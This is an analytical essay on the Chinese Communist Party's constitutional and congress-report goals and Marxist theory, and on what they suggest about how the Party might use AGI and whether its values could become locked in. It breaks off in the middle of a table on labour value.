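# The Chinese Communist Party's long-term goals and what they imply for a world after AGI

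## The question, the basic ideas and the kinds of evidence

The Chinese Communist Party ("the Party") has governed the People's Republic of China since 1949. Its constitution, revised at its 2022 congress, sets out its long-term goals, which are to "basically" achieve socialist modernization by 2035, to build a "great modern socialist country" by mid-century, and eventually to realize communism (Communist Party of China, 2023). The Party ties the mid-century date, in practice 2049, to national rejuvenation, its name for restoring China to wealth, strength and standing. Party leaders wrote these goals for a country in which people do the work. If the Party controlled AI that could do nearly all of that work, what would it use the AI for, and could it later change its mind?

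People who write about AI policy have mostly treated this question as a contest between the US and Chinese governments. In the online forum thread *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, the original poster, a citizen of neither country, complained that American commentators treat the superiority of a US-controlled system as an axiom. The poster asked what it would even mean to align an AI with "Marxism with Chinese characteristics" or with the American Constitution. One contributor expected the Party to share wealth more evenly than Washington would. Others pointed to the repression in Xinjiang and the absence of elections. Nearly all of them based their arguments on how the two governments behave now, under pressures that very capable AI might remove.

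In December 2026 the strongest publicly available AI systems are American, while the best open-weight ones (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on a common index. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models with 337, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the real gap is uncertain, and it may differ by field. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to *AI race splits in two as China wages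 open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026). Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. The gap bears on whether the Party will ever control the most powerful systems, which is a separate question from what it would do with them.

### The Party and the state

China is a Leninist party-state, in which the Party decides and the government administers. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) describes how the two hierarchies interlock down to the level of small towns. At every level the Party leader outranks the government leader, so a provincial Party secretary outranks the governor. The armed forces formally serve the Party, not the country. The legislature, the National People's Congress, passes laws and approves the budget and the national development plans, but its delegates all come from Party candidate lists. If the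 Chinese state controlled AI, the Party would therefore control it, and no body outside the Party has the standing to hold the Party to different goals.

The Party has 100.3 million members, about 7 percent of the population. It is led by a Central Committee of 205, a Politburo of 23 and a Standing Committee of seven, with Xi Jinping as general secretary since 2012. The members of an organisation that large don't all want the same things, so "the Party's ends" can mean the goals stated in its texts or the goals of a few people at the top. That group has been shrinking. Xi broke with precedent by taking third terms in 2022 and 2023. Since 2023 he has also purged the senior military so thoroughly that, by the Congressional Research Service's count in April 2026, one uniformed officer was still actively serving on the commission that commands the armed forces.

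### AGI, transformative AI, lock-in and reflection

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) set the threshold above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever its abilities, so a system could fall short of AGI and still be transformative. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AGI to bring transformation quickly, because human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year while the total cognitive labour of AI grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once AI's share of research becomes large, they argue, a century of technical progress could fit into a decade.

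Value lock-in occurs when one set of values governs for a very long time and nobody can in practice change it. The essay *What is lock-in?* compares several definitions, which differ in ways that matter for China. Under one, a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel's definition is stricter and requires an AGI "singleton" (a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top) whose values stay fixed. A Party that ruled China unchanged for ten thousand years beside other independent powers would meet the first definition but not Riedel's.

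Reflection about values is a process in which a society can examine its basic aims, hear objections to them and revise them. Values can also change without anyone examining them, and a society that reflects may keep the values it had. Reflection also differs from correcting policy, because a government can drop a failed farm programme without asking whether the programme's aim was good.

### Historical materialism

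The Party takes its theory of why societies change from Karl Marx, who set it out in the January 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*. The theory starts with the productive forces, which are the labour, tools, materials and technology a society produces with. To use them, people enter into relations of production, which determine who owns things, who directs the work and who receives the product. Law and politics form a superstructure that rests on these relations, as do the ideas through which people understand their situation. Societies change because the productive forces tend to grow while property relations stay the same. Relations that once helped production begin to hold it back, and become what Marx called fetters. A period of social revolution follows, new relations replace the old, and sooner or later the superstructure changes too.

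The passage from feudalism to capitalism is the standard example. Early industry needed people it could hire, but a peasant bound to a lord's estate could not leave to work in a mill. Capitalism required workers who were "doubly free", a phrase of Marx's that *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* explains. They were free to work for any employer who would have them, and "free" of any way to live except by selling their hours. Law and politics changed to suit, and contracts replaced inherited duties.

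Philosophers disagree about whether the theory is true. G. A. Cohen gave it its most careful modern statement in 1978, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews the debate that followed. Marx held that technology explains the economic structure, but he also wrote that capitalism constantly revolutionises technology, which seems to make the explanation circular. Cohen answered that a structure lasts *because* it develops the productive forces, much as birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Jon Elster objected that this explains history by purposes that nobody actually has. Biologists can explain the bird's bones by natural selection, but Marxists have not agreed on a similar mechanism for economic structures. Cohen replied that good enough evidence of the pattern would justify the explanation even before anyone found the mechanism, as it would have done for the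 bones before Darwin. But the evidence is patchy. Some societies stagnated for long periods without any revolution, perhaps because a ruling class cared more about keeping power than about output.

The Party has turned the theory into policy. Its constitution commits it to "release and develop the productive forces" and, to that end, to reform whatever in the relations of production and the superstructure does not suit them. Marx expected the mismatch between these and the productive forces to grow until it broke the old order, whereas the Party expects to correct it while staying in power. AI is a productive force, so officials who want to change institutions as AI advances can justify this with the Party's own doctrine.

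That reason has limits that matter for a world after AGI. The theory can help identify an institution that obstructs production, but it gives little help with the question of what the production is for. It also relies on scarcity. Cohen traced the growth of technology to people's rational efforts to overcome scarcity, so if AGI ended most of it, the pressure that is supposed to dislodge outdated institutions would weaken. Marxists can reply that abundance is the precondition for communism. A sceptic can answer that abundance would equally allow a ruling group to keep things as they are, since stagnation would no longer do it much harm.

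### Final ends and instrumental goals

People pursue a final end for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it gets them something else. Political leaders seldom distinguish the two in their programmes because they seldom need to. The Party calls development its "top priority" and judges its work by whether it benefits the productive forces, adds to the country's overall strength and improves living standards. Economic growth can serve all three at once, so an outsider cannot tell from a growth target which of them the leadership values for its own sake.

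If AGI makes goods cheap and plentiful and no foreign power can threaten the country any longer, leaders who adopted a growth target only to feed people and deter rivals can drop it. Leaders who value national output or power for its own sake would keep the target, and their machines would go on building factories and weapons beyond any need for them. Two governments with identical plans today could therefore act very differently after AGI.

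The same test applies to how a government treats its people. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials, and has reason to keep them reasonably content because they may desert. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that automated forces and bureaucracies built to obey a ruler would remove this dependence. A leadership that had raised living standards only to stay in power would then no longer have a reason to do so, while one that cared about people's welfare would continue and have far more to give. Censorship that serves only to protect the regime would also lose its purpose once nothing threatened the regime, but leaders who want uniform belief for its own sake would keep censoring, with better tools.

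The forum thread contains a small example of this. One contributor, responding to the hope that the Party would distribute AGI's wealth generously, wrote that Xi opposes "welfarism", in the sense of handouts to a lazy population. The contributor offered two explanations, both of which lead to the same modest welfare state today. The leadership may be worried about the budget, in which case enough new wealth would remove the objection. Or it may believe that hardship builds character, in which case the objection would remain however wealthy China became.

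Some constraints would remain after AGI. Rank and territory would still be scarce whatever machines could make, and rivals may have AGI of their own. An organisation that trains and promotes its officials for hitting a target may also come to value the target for its own sake, even after the original reason for it has gone. So even if we knew why the Party adopted a goal, there would be some doubt about whether it would give the goal up after AGI.

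### What each kind of evidence can show

Official texts are the most plentiful evidence, and they matter because officials must act on them. Under Article 4 of the Party constitution, a member who disagrees with a resolution may state reservations and appeal as far as the Central Committee, but must resolutely carry it out in the meantime. A sentence in a congress report thus becomes an instruction to millions of officials, so leaders have reason to word it with care. The texts are weaker evidence of what leaders believe, because a cynic and a believer would make the same statements and neither would lose anything by it. Marx warned in the 1859 preface against judging an individual by what he thinks about himself, or a period of upheaval by its own consciousness. The texts also bind leaders less tightly than the officials who carry them out, and they are weak on priorities, since a document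 can list prosperity, strength, democracy and harmony as goals without showing which would take priority in a conflict. Party theorists write more freely about the distant future, but they do not decide policy.

Plans and budgets are harder to fake, because money spent on computer chips cannot also be spent on pensions. They show what the leadership wants enough to pay for under present conditions. But they are limited as evidence of its long-term goals, since nearly any such goal, kind or cruel, would give a government in China's position a reason to invest in advanced technology.

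The Party's past revisions show what it has been able to change. It has issued three formal resolutions on its own history, in 1945, 1981 and 2021. The latest, the CPC Central Committee's *中共中央关于党的百年奋斗重大成就和历史经验的决议*, is usually called the History Resolution in English. One forum contributor thought America more likely than China to change course after AGI, but used China after Mao as an example of a state that transforms its economic system while paying lip service to the old creed. Such cases are good evidence that the Party can revise a great deal, but they come from a period when it was poor and faced stronger rivals, and its leaders grew old and died. A secure and wealthy Party might feel none of the pressure that produced the earlier changes, or it might feel safe enough to allow questions it once thought dangerous.

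Researchers can also test AI models by putting the same questions to Chinese and foreign systems and comparing the answers. These tests show what developers have built into a product, intentionally or not. They do not by themselves show whether a regulator, a company or the training text produced a given answer, or what the Party would want from a far more capable system. The tests still matter for lock-in. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that constitutions and scriptures helped institutions last for centuries because people could copy them unchanged, and that AI might similarly let a regime preserve its values.

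No government has ever existed without scarcity, rivals or a need for human supporters, so claims about one rest on philosophical argument. The premises are often guesses about motives or about technology that does not exist, and the conclusions are no more reliable than those guesses. Writers on the subject sometimes admit this. One had claimed that transformative AI could make societies stable for billions of years, and later, in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, called the main defence of that claim "pretty hand-wavy".

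## What the Party's constitution and congress reports set as goals

The Party's constitution opens with a long General Program that describes what the Party is and what it is for. Every five years, a national congress revises the Program and hears the general secretary's report on recent years and plans for the years ahead. The latest congress adopted the current version of the Program on 22 October 2022, six days after Xi delivered his report.

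In its constitution, the Communist Party of China calls communism its "highest ideal and ultimate goal". The 2017 version contained the same sentence, and Article 2 of the current version still obliges members to dedicate their lives to communism. The Party gives no date for achieving it. According to the constitution, communism can come only when socialist society is "fully developed and highly advanced". China is still in the primary stage of socialism, which a country that started out poor cannot skip and which "will take over a century". The constitution doesn't specify when that century began, but Chinese socialism cannot be older than the People's Republic, founded in 1949, so the primary stage must run past 2049. On the Party's own timeline, China would therefore still be in this stage when it reached all its dated goals.

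The Party calls itself the vanguard of the working class, the Chinese people and the Chinese nation. It claims to represent the basic interests of "the greatest possible majority" of Chinese people and to have "no special interests of its own" beyond those. If that is true, a Party that controlled AGI would use it for the good of nearly everyone in China. The claim also makes opposition hard to justify, because if the Party already represents the people, its critics can hardly claim to do so. Xi (2021) said in *Speech at the Ceremony Marking the Centenary* that any attempt to divide the Party from the people is "bound to fail".

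Even the greatest possible majority leaves some people out. The Program commits the Party to a "people's democratic dictatorship" and predicts that some class struggle will continue for a long time. It requires officials to distinguish conflicts "between us and enemies" from conflicts "among the people", but gives no criteria for deciding who is an enemy.

### The goals for 2021, 2035 and 2049

The Party has already declared one of its dated goals met. The First Centenary Goal was to build a "moderately prosperous society in all respects" by the Party's hundredth anniversary, and on 1 July 2021 Xi announced that China had done it and had ended absolute poverty. In his report to the congress, *Hold High the Great Banner of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics*, Xi (2022) said that close to 100 million poor rural people had escaped poverty and that average disposable income had risen in ten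 years from 16,500 to 35,100 yuan. These are substantial gains, but the Party set the goal, chose the measures and announced the result itself, and it will presumably do the same in 2049.

The next date is 2035, by which the Party wants to have "basically" achieved socialist modernization. It had originally planned to do so by around 2049. In his report to the 2017 congress, which the USC US-China Institute hosts in English, Xi said that China had met two earlier goals ahead of time. He then moved the date for basic modernization up to 2035 and set a more ambitious goal for 2049. This is only one precedent, but it suggests that if AI made the 2049 goal easy to reach, the leadership might raise the goal again.

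Xi's goals for 2035 included income per head on a par with a "mid-level developed country", a larger middle-income group, fair access to basic public services, government under law and falling carbon emissions. Compared with his 2017 list, this one adds a stronger national security system, modernized armed forces, and self-reliance in science and technology. The 2017 list included the people's rights "to participate and to develop as equals". In roughly the same place, the later list has an improved system of "whole-process people's democracy", the Party's name for elections, consultation and oversight under its own leadership. Xi told the 2022 congress that foreign attempts to "suppress and contain" China might escalate at any time. The security goals could therefore be a response to that danger, and the Party might drop them if it passed, but the list alone doesn't show whether it would.

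Apart from the adjectives in the official formula, the 2022 report describes China at mid-century in one sentence. China is to be a country that "leads the world in terms of composite national strength and international influence". Composite national strength is the Party's term for economic, military, technological and other power taken together. Xi gave a fuller description in 2017, in the USC US-China Institute text, which includes world leadership in strength and influence as one goal among several. By mid-century the Party is also to have "basically" achieved common prosperity, its goal of narrower gaps in income and services. People are to live "happier, safer, and healthier lives", and the system of government is to be fully modern. Read alone, the 2022 sentence could therefore suggest that the Party wants power above all.

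The aim of leading the world in strength is unusual because it is comparative. If machines made medicine and housing cheap, everyone in China could live a healthier life without making anyone elsewhere worse off. But only one country can lead the world in strength, and it has to stay ahead of the others however rich it already is. Of all the aims for 2049, this one gives a government the clearest reason to keep accumulating power after its people have everything they need. We can't tell from the texts how much weight the leadership would give it at that point.

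The Party's official goal is for China to be "prosperous, strong, democratic, culturally advanced, harmonious, and beautiful" by 2049. The first two words are a single term in Chinese, so the list has five qualities. These correspond to the five fields (economic, political, cultural, social and ecological) into which the Party divides its work. The General Program has a passage on each field.

| Quality | What the Party puts under it in the General Program |
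|---|---|
| Prosperous and strong | Public ownership as the mainstay, with private business beside it; a "decisive role" for markets in allocating resources; global leadership in science and technology |
| Democratic | People's congresses, consultation, elections, human rights and the rule of law, combined with Party leadership |
| Culturally advanced | Marxism as the guiding ideology; core socialist values; patriotism; renewal of traditional culture; protection against "decadent capitalist and feudal ideas" |
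| Harmonious | Higher living standards, fairer sharing of the gains, public order, action against crime and threats to security |
| Beautiful | Conservation of resources, strict environmental protection, healthy ecosystems |

The Center for Strategic Translation's *Great Rejuvenation of the Chinese Nation*, an entry in a glossary of Party terms, interprets democracy, culture and harmony as describing the relationship the Party wants with a unified nation. The General Program supports this reading. A "democratic" China in this sense has elections and consultation, but its voters cannot replace the Party, and a "culturally advanced" China has an official philosophy. Foreign readers who give these adjectives their everyday English meanings will expect a more liberal country than the Party has described.

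The Party treats unification with Taiwan as a condition of rejuvenation, although it is not among the adjectives that describe the goal. The General Program lists it as one of three "historic tasks", along with modernization and promoting world peace and common development. Xi called China's full reunification "essential" to rejuvenation in 2017 and a "natural requirement" of it in 2022. He preferred peaceful means but would "never promise to renounce the use of force". He also offered talks with people from all of Taiwan's parties, but did not make unification depend on their consent. By these texts, a China that fit all the adjectives but did not govern Taiwan would still fall short of rejuvenation. Abundance would not change that, because the goal is about who governs Taiwan.

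### Where "rejuvenation" comes from

The language of rejuvenation is older than the Party. The Center for Strategic Translation traces it to Sun Yat-sen and the nationalists who overthrew the last imperial dynasty and dreamed of returning China to the centre of human civilization. Party leaders have described national rejuvenation as their central mission since 1987. The Chinese phrase could also mean rejuvenation of the Chinese "race", according to the Center's glossary. The Party uses "nation" to include all of China's officially recognised ethnic groups, and Xi regularly extends the appeal to Chinese people overseas.

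"Rejuvenation" implies an earlier decline, which the Party dates to the Opium War of 1840. In the centenary speech, Xi described a great civilization of more than 5,000 years that foreign aggression reduced to a "semi-colonial, semi-feudal society". He said the country suffered "intense humiliation" and that every attempt by rebels and reformers to rescue it, from the Taiping rebellion of the 1850s to the revolution of 1911, failed until the Party, founded in 1921, succeeded. This account makes the recovery of China's standing a matter of justice. It also gives the Party a claim to rule that does not depend on elections, because in this account only the Party achieved what the whole nation wanted.

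Both of the major official statements of 2021 fit the rest of Chinese history into this account. Xi divided the Party's century into four periods and introduced each with the words "To realize national rejuvenation". In the History Resolution, the CCP Central Committee assigned tasks to each period in the same way. It said that the war that brought the Party to power created the "fundamental social conditions" for rejuvenation, and that the socialist revolution of the 1950s laid its political and institutional foundations. The Committee thus also presented as a stage in the nation's recovery a revolution that Communists at the time had described as the start of a new kind of society.

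In the official English version of his speech, Xi said that rejuvenation was the "one ultimate goal" that tied together everything the Party had done. The constitution reserves almost the same words for communism. Part of this conflict comes from translation, because Xi's Chinese word was *zhuti*, which means "theme". In a Party document that China Daily (2021) carried eight weeks later, the same idea is translated as just "one goal". Still, both the speech and the document describe a century of communist struggle as an effort to restore a nation.

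Party leaders see no conflict between communism and national rejuvenation. In *Speech by President Xi Jinping at a Ceremony Marking the 95th Anniversary* (2016), Xi paired the "great ideal" of communism with the "common ideal" of Chinese socialism and asked members to be loyal to both. In 2017 he said that the Party had taken up communism and rejuvenation together at its founding. On this view, communism is the Party members' distant aim, while rejuvenation is something the whole nation can work for now. The Center for Strategic Translation's less flattering explanation is that, as communism recedes into the future, the leadership has bet on restoring lost greatness as the one cause everyone will strive for.

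That is an inference about motives, and Xi's own words can be read either way. In 2016 he called the collapse of belief the most dangerous kind of collapse and said that a party's decline often begins with the loss of its ideals. A sincere communist would say this, but so would a leader who mainly wanted to hold a very large organisation together. His motive would matter a good deal after AGI, because rejuvenation is for one nation, while Marx's communism was meant for workers everywhere.

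### Xi Jinping Thought: mostly methods

The Party summarizes Xi Jinping Thought, the doctrine its constitution requires all members to study, in numbered lists. In 2017 it had eight main points and fourteen policy commitments. The 2021 resolution contains ten main points, and in 2022 Xi added thirteen "areas of achievement" to the official summary. Most of this material is about how to govern, including reform, government by law, the role of markets, armed forces that obey the Party, and discipline among officials.

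A few of the points do state ends. One is modernization and rejuvenation, which the CCP Central Committee called the "overarching task". Another follows from the principal contradiction, the main social problem that defines the Party's work in a given period. It is currently the gap between people's growing needs for a better life and "unbalanced and inadequate development", and closing it is supposed to bring "well-rounded human development" and common prosperity. Xi has also called people's hopes for a better life the "immutable goal" of modernization. A government that took this goal seriously would have many uses for AGI even if it had no rivals left.

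The point on foreign policy is harder to classify, because what had looked like a goal for the world now appears alongside a national one. The 2017 list, in the USC US-China Institute text, gives Chinese diplomacy two aims, a new type of international relations and a "community with a shared future for mankind". The 2021 version keeps both but puts two others before them, to "serve national rejuvenation" and to "promote human progress".

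Party leadership also moved from last of eight main points in 2017 to first of ten in 2021, ahead of rejuvenation. This shouldn't carry too much weight, because leadership already headed the fourteen commitments in 2017 and the Party does not claim to rank its lists by importance. But Chinese officials read such lists closely, and the drafters would have known that.

Xi has also allowed the doctrine to develop within limits. He told the 2022 congress that Marxism is no "rigid dogma", that theoretical innovation has no end, and that members must "dare to say what has never been said". In the same passage, he said they must "never waver" in upholding Marxism's core principles, the Party's leadership in every field, and China's own form of socialism. Under this instruction, members may propose a new theory of how to reach the Party's goals, or even of what stage China has reached, but they may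 not propose that somebody else lead. In practice, the Party has revised a great deal within those limits.

### Is Party leadership a means or an end?

The Party's constitution and congress reports support more than one way of ranking the Party's own leadership among its goals. They therefore leave unclear whether the Party would regard its goals as achieved if China in 2049 were rich, strong, clean and united with Taiwan but governed by a different party.

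Several passages present Party leadership as a means. At the end of his 2022 report, Xi called it "the path we must take" to uphold Chinese socialism, and called Chinese socialism the path to rejuvenation. The congress resolution that approved the new constitution, in Xinhua's *Full text of resolution on Party Constitution amendment* (2022), describes leadership as a "fundamental guarantee" for achieving rejuvenation. If leadership mattered only as a means to rejuvenation, the imaginary China would be a success, and Party rule could in principle end once rejuvenation was complete or something else could achieve it better.

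The Party has always presented its leadership as essential to national rejuvenation. Xi said in 2017 that rejuvenation would be "just wishful thinking" without it, and in 2021 that all of modern Chinese history proved this. If leaders believe this, they will never see a reason to consider an alternative, however capable AI becomes. They would also expect rejuvenation to be reversed if the Party gave up power after achieving it.

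Other passages make the Party's leadership part of the goal's definition. The Communist Party of China calls its own leadership the "most essential attribute" of socialism with Chinese characteristics, and Xi defines Chinese modernization as modernization "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". Because the 2049 goal is a great modern *socialist* country, the imaginary China would not have met it, however well its people lived. But the General Program does not extend this definition to communism, so the Party has not committed itself in that document to existing forever.

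A few phrases in these documents treat the Party's continued rule as close to a goal in itself. Under the constitution's General Program, the Party should "forever stand at the forefront of the times". Xi told the 2022 congress that upholding the Central Committee's unified leadership is the "highest political principle", and he urged members to consolidate the Party's position as "the long-term governing party". When he listed the dangers the country had faced ten years earlier, he named the threat to the Party's long-term governance before the threats to national security and the people's wellbeing.

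The Party's ranking of its security goals reads differently depending on the translation. China Daily (2025) reported an English summary of a white paper on national security that calls the people's security the "ultimate goal" and political security the "fundamental task", which sounds like an end followed by a means. The Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History* translates the same definition from the Chinese with the people's security as the "guide" and political security as the "root". According to the International Campaign for Tibet's *CCP Regime Dominance at the Core of China's National Security*, the full Chinese text equates political security with the continuation of Party rule. The campaign is a critic of Beijing, but its reading fits the Party's other statements. Even so, political security can be indispensable without being the final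 goal, and no official text says that the Party should rule for the sake of ruling.

The definitional reading has the best support, since the Party wrote it into the constitution and has repeated it in nearly the same words since at least 2017. But a government would keep the Party in charge for as long as China remains in the socialist stage whether it saw the Party's leadership as an indispensable means, a defining feature or an end in itself. The three readings would lead to different actions only if the leadership became convinced that China could flourish without the Party, which members are not allowed to argue.

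The texts now also tie the Party's leadership to Xi personally. Since 2022 members have had a formal duty to uphold his "core position" in the Central Committee and in the Party as a whole, and the resolution that Xinhua published calls that position a "decisive factor" in the country's successes. The Party could pursue its goals long after Xi, who was born in 1953, but the constitution does not settle whether a successor would inherit the duty of loyalty along with the office. If AI allowed a leader's instructions to outlast him, it would matter whether "Party leadership" meant the institution, which has changed its positions before, or the views of the person at its core.

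### What the texts leave open

For the period between 2049 and communism, the official plan gives no dates or intermediate goals and refers only to a "long historical process". The documents also assume that people will go on working. Under the General Program, "distribution according to work" is the main way people receive income, and the Party must respect labour and talent. The Xi report of 2022 lists AI with biotechnology and new materials among new engines of growth, and the plans for the armed forces call for "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". In both places AI is a tool for goals the Party already had. Apart from the general promise of common prosperity, the General Program provides no principle for sharing out what machines produce when most people have no work.

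The Party speaks of people outside China in friendly terms but in little detail. It says it cherishes "humanity's shared values", which it lists as peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. Xi has promised that China will "never seek hegemony" at any stage of its development, and that it will give more money to poorer countries. Most of these commitments are about states respecting one another's sovereignty and not interfering in one another's affairs. They leave open what a Chinese government with overwhelming power would owe to a farmer in Kenya, and whether it would help her if her own government refused. They also leave open how a country that leads the world in strength and influence would keep its promise not to dominate.

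The Party has not said what would count as completing rejuvenation either. Unification with Taiwan comes closest to a test that an outsider could apply. The adjectives are so broad that almost any policy falls under them, as the Center for Strategic Translation observes, and the 2017 list for mid-century uses phrases such as "new heights" in every dimension. Xi opened his 2022 report by describing the Party as dedicated to "lasting greatness for the Chinese nation". Unlike a target level of income, lasting greatness has no end point, so leaders who wanted a reason to continue past 2049 could keep the same stated goal.

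## Communism as the final aim, and what theorists say AI changes

The Party calls communism its ultimate goal in its constitution but does not describe it there. Marx's fullest description is in the *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, comments he sent to German socialists in May 1875 on the draft programme of their new party. He divided communist society into two phases, and Party doctrine still follows that division.

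### Marx's two phases and the end of the state

In the first phase of communism, everyone owns the factories, land and machines in common. Society sets aside part of what it produces to replace worn-out equipment, expand production and insure against accidents. It sets aside more for administration, schools, health services and people who cannot work. Workers share the rest according to each one's contribution. A worker receives a certificate for the hours worked, less a deduction for the common funds, and exchanges it for goods that took that many hours to make.

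Marx thought this rule was an advance on capitalism but still unfair. If two workers each hold certificates for 40 hours, but one lives alone and the other supports three children, each person in the larger household gets a quarter of what the worker living alone gets. A stronger worker also earns more than a weaker one. Marx called this "bourgeois right" because it applies one standard to people who differ, and he considered it unavoidable in a society that had just left capitalism.

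The higher phase has a different rule: "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs!" Marx set three conditions for reaching it. The division of labour must no longer confine people to one kind of task or separate those who think from those who work with their hands. Work must have become "life's prime want", something people would choose to do anyway. And production must have grown enough to make wealth abundant. AGI could plainly help with abundance, and it might free people from narrow jobs. The condition about work is harder to apply, because Marx imagined people enjoying work that society needed, and after AGI society might not need it.

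Marx said less about government. He wrote that between capitalism and communism the state "can be nothing but the revolutionary dictatorship of the proletariat". He then asked which functions of the present state would survive under communism, and left the question to future science. Lenin was more definite in *The State and Revolution*, where he defined the state as a machine that one class uses to hold down another. He argued that in the first phase of communism, which he said people usually call socialism, some state must remain to protect common property and ensure that people receive goods according to their work. In the higher phase, he thought, there would be no classes left to hold down and no rations to enforce. People would follow the basic rules of social life out of habit, and bystanders would deal with the occasional offender, much as a crowd breaks up a fight. The state then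 "withers away". Lenin would not say how long this would take or what form it would have, "because there is no material for answering these questions".

### How Xi describes communism

In January 2013, shortly after becoming general secretary, Xi gave the new Central Committee his view of how far off communism is. He quoted Deng Xiaoping, who led China's market reforms from 1978, as expecting that consolidating and developing socialism would take many generations, "a dozen or even several dozens" (*Issues Concerning Socialism with Chinese Characteristics*, official English text, 2024). Xi pointed out that only 70-odd generations separate Confucius from the present. At that rate, a dozen generations would last about four centuries, and three dozen well over a thousand years.

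Although communism is a distant goal, Xi treated it as binding on Party members now. He said that colleagues who find it unattainable lack faith in historical materialism, and that the Party would lose its way without the ideal. He also said that officials' commitment to communism can be judged by whether they serve the people wholeheartedly, bear hardship first and enjoy comfort last, work hard, stay honest, and would die for the ideal. An official could meet all these criteria without doing anything to bring about distribution by need or the end of the state, so in practice the ideal mainly governs how members behave under the present system.

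Xi also warned against impatience. He called it unrealistic to dream of achieving communism overnight and told the Committee to correct "erroneous ideas that go beyond our current stage". He made the same point in a May 2018 speech on the two-hundredth anniversary of Marx's birth. In *Study and Practice Marxism* (2025), the official English extract from that speech, he described communism as a long process with step-by-step milestones and urged members to strive for it throughout their lives. He quoted Marx and Engels on a future of ample wealth, leisure and "the truest and fullest freedom to all". The policies he drew from this were better childcare, schools, jobs, medical care, pensions and housing. The English versions of both speeches are extracts, and neither mentions the withering away of the state. In 2018 Xi said that state agencies must change "from controlling the public to serving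 them", but he also called for stronger Party leadership over everything.

The 2013 speech is better evidence of what Xi believes than most of his speeches because he gave it behind closed doors, although he was still addressing several hundred powerful colleagues whose loyalty he needed. Palladium's *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019) recounts that the Party first released only a very short version, and that its main ideological journal, *Qiushi*, printed a much longer one six years later. Nobody outside knows what the editors changed. Palladium's commentary notes that Xi used religious vocabulary, asking for "faith", devotion and sacrifice, and finds that he asserted the link between Marx's theory and China's present institutions more than he proved it.

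Neither text mentions AI. Deng's estimate assumed that people would do the work of development, at a human pace. The Party makes communism depend on conditions rather than a date, so a theorist could argue, without contradicting the doctrine, that AGI would shorten the dozens of generations to a few decades. Several Chinese writers have made similar arguments.

### Why some theorists think AI brings communism nearer

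In *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism* (2018), Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued that mass unemployment would lead to the nationalisation of AI. He thought markets are tolerable only while industry gives most people jobs. Once robots take those jobs, he expected the owners to refuse to support the unemployed and the public to demand that the state support everyone. In his version of Marx's slogan, people would receive according to their needs because an AI economy could not give them all work and a living wage. He also thought AI could process enough information to finally make a planned economy work.

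Chen Mingsheng (2024), an economist at the China University of Political Science and Law, took a similar view in an article on AI and common prosperity. He expected automation to become perhaps the main way of producing material wealth, and to give public ownership a growing competitive advantage over private ownership. He argued that a basic income for the whole population, or something like it, would then become necessary, justified and feasible. This goes well beyond present policy, under which income is supposed to depend mainly on work.

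Mass unemployment would create a demand for redistribution, but a government could meet it by taxing private AI companies and paying everyone an allowance. Feng argues for going further because he thinks AI is too dangerous for private hands and only "a strong and stable state" can keep society safe from it. But that is also a reason to keep the state, so his route to communism leads away from the stateless society Marx and Lenin had in mind.

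In *AI已经到来，共产主义还会远吗* ("AI has arrived, can communism be far behind?", 2018), the Fudan University economist Kou Zonglai was more tentative. He told readers they could read the article as economics or as science fiction. People whom AI replaces in mass production can do what AI cannot, he wrote, or move into markets too small to be worth automating, or come to see work as a benefit instead of a burden. The last of these is Marx's communism, but Kou thought society would first have to resolve the conflict between private ownership and production that involves everyone.

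Another argument links AI to communism through free time. In manuscripts of 1857 and 1858, Marx used the term "general intellect" for social knowledge that has become a direct force of production by being built into machines. Chen Junkun presented AI as the modern form of this intellect in *Artificial Intelligence and the Realization of General Intelligence* (2026), one of several articles from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's main research body in the field. Chen wrote that when machines have completely replaced human labour, wealth will be measured by free time instead of labour time. People could then develop themselves in the arts and sciences. *Big Data Technology System and Marx's Theory of Future Society*, an article from the Beijing Institute of Technology, makes the stronger claim that the new technology has already confirmed Marx's theory of the future beyond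 dispute.

In *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026), Yanis Varoufakis, a Marxist-influenced economist and former Greek finance minister, recalls a professor in a leading Chinese economics department telling him two years earlier that most colleagues paid only "lip service to Marxism". The minority who were committed Marxists feared what Varoufakis calls a rent trap, in which competition lowers industrial profits, investors move their money into property and other assets that yield rent, and industry declines. The collapse of the property developer Evergrande suggested that China was close to one.

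AI has made these economists more hopeful. They argue that American companies build AI agents to rent out as services, whereas Chinese companies use AI to automate the production of physical goods, and even small manufacturers can get the models for very little money. They expect goods to become so abundant that their exchange-value, what they fetch in trade, collapses. In their view, capitalism could not survive the loss of profit, but the Chinese state can tolerate it and distribute the goods. Varoufakis does not name the economists and says they were a small minority, so his article is evidence that the idea has supporters in Chinese universities, but not that officials share it.

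### A coat that takes ten hours, then one, then six minutes

In Marx's theory, the value of a good is the labour time a society normally needs to make it, including the labour already in its materials and in the wear on machines. Its use-value is its usefulness. For example, better machines might cut the labour time needed to make a coat from 10 hours to 1 hour, and then to six minutes.

| Labour needed per coat | Value of one coat | Coats made in 1,000 hours | Total value of those coats | Hours needed for 1,000 coats |
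|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10 hours | 100 | 1,000 hours | 10,000 |
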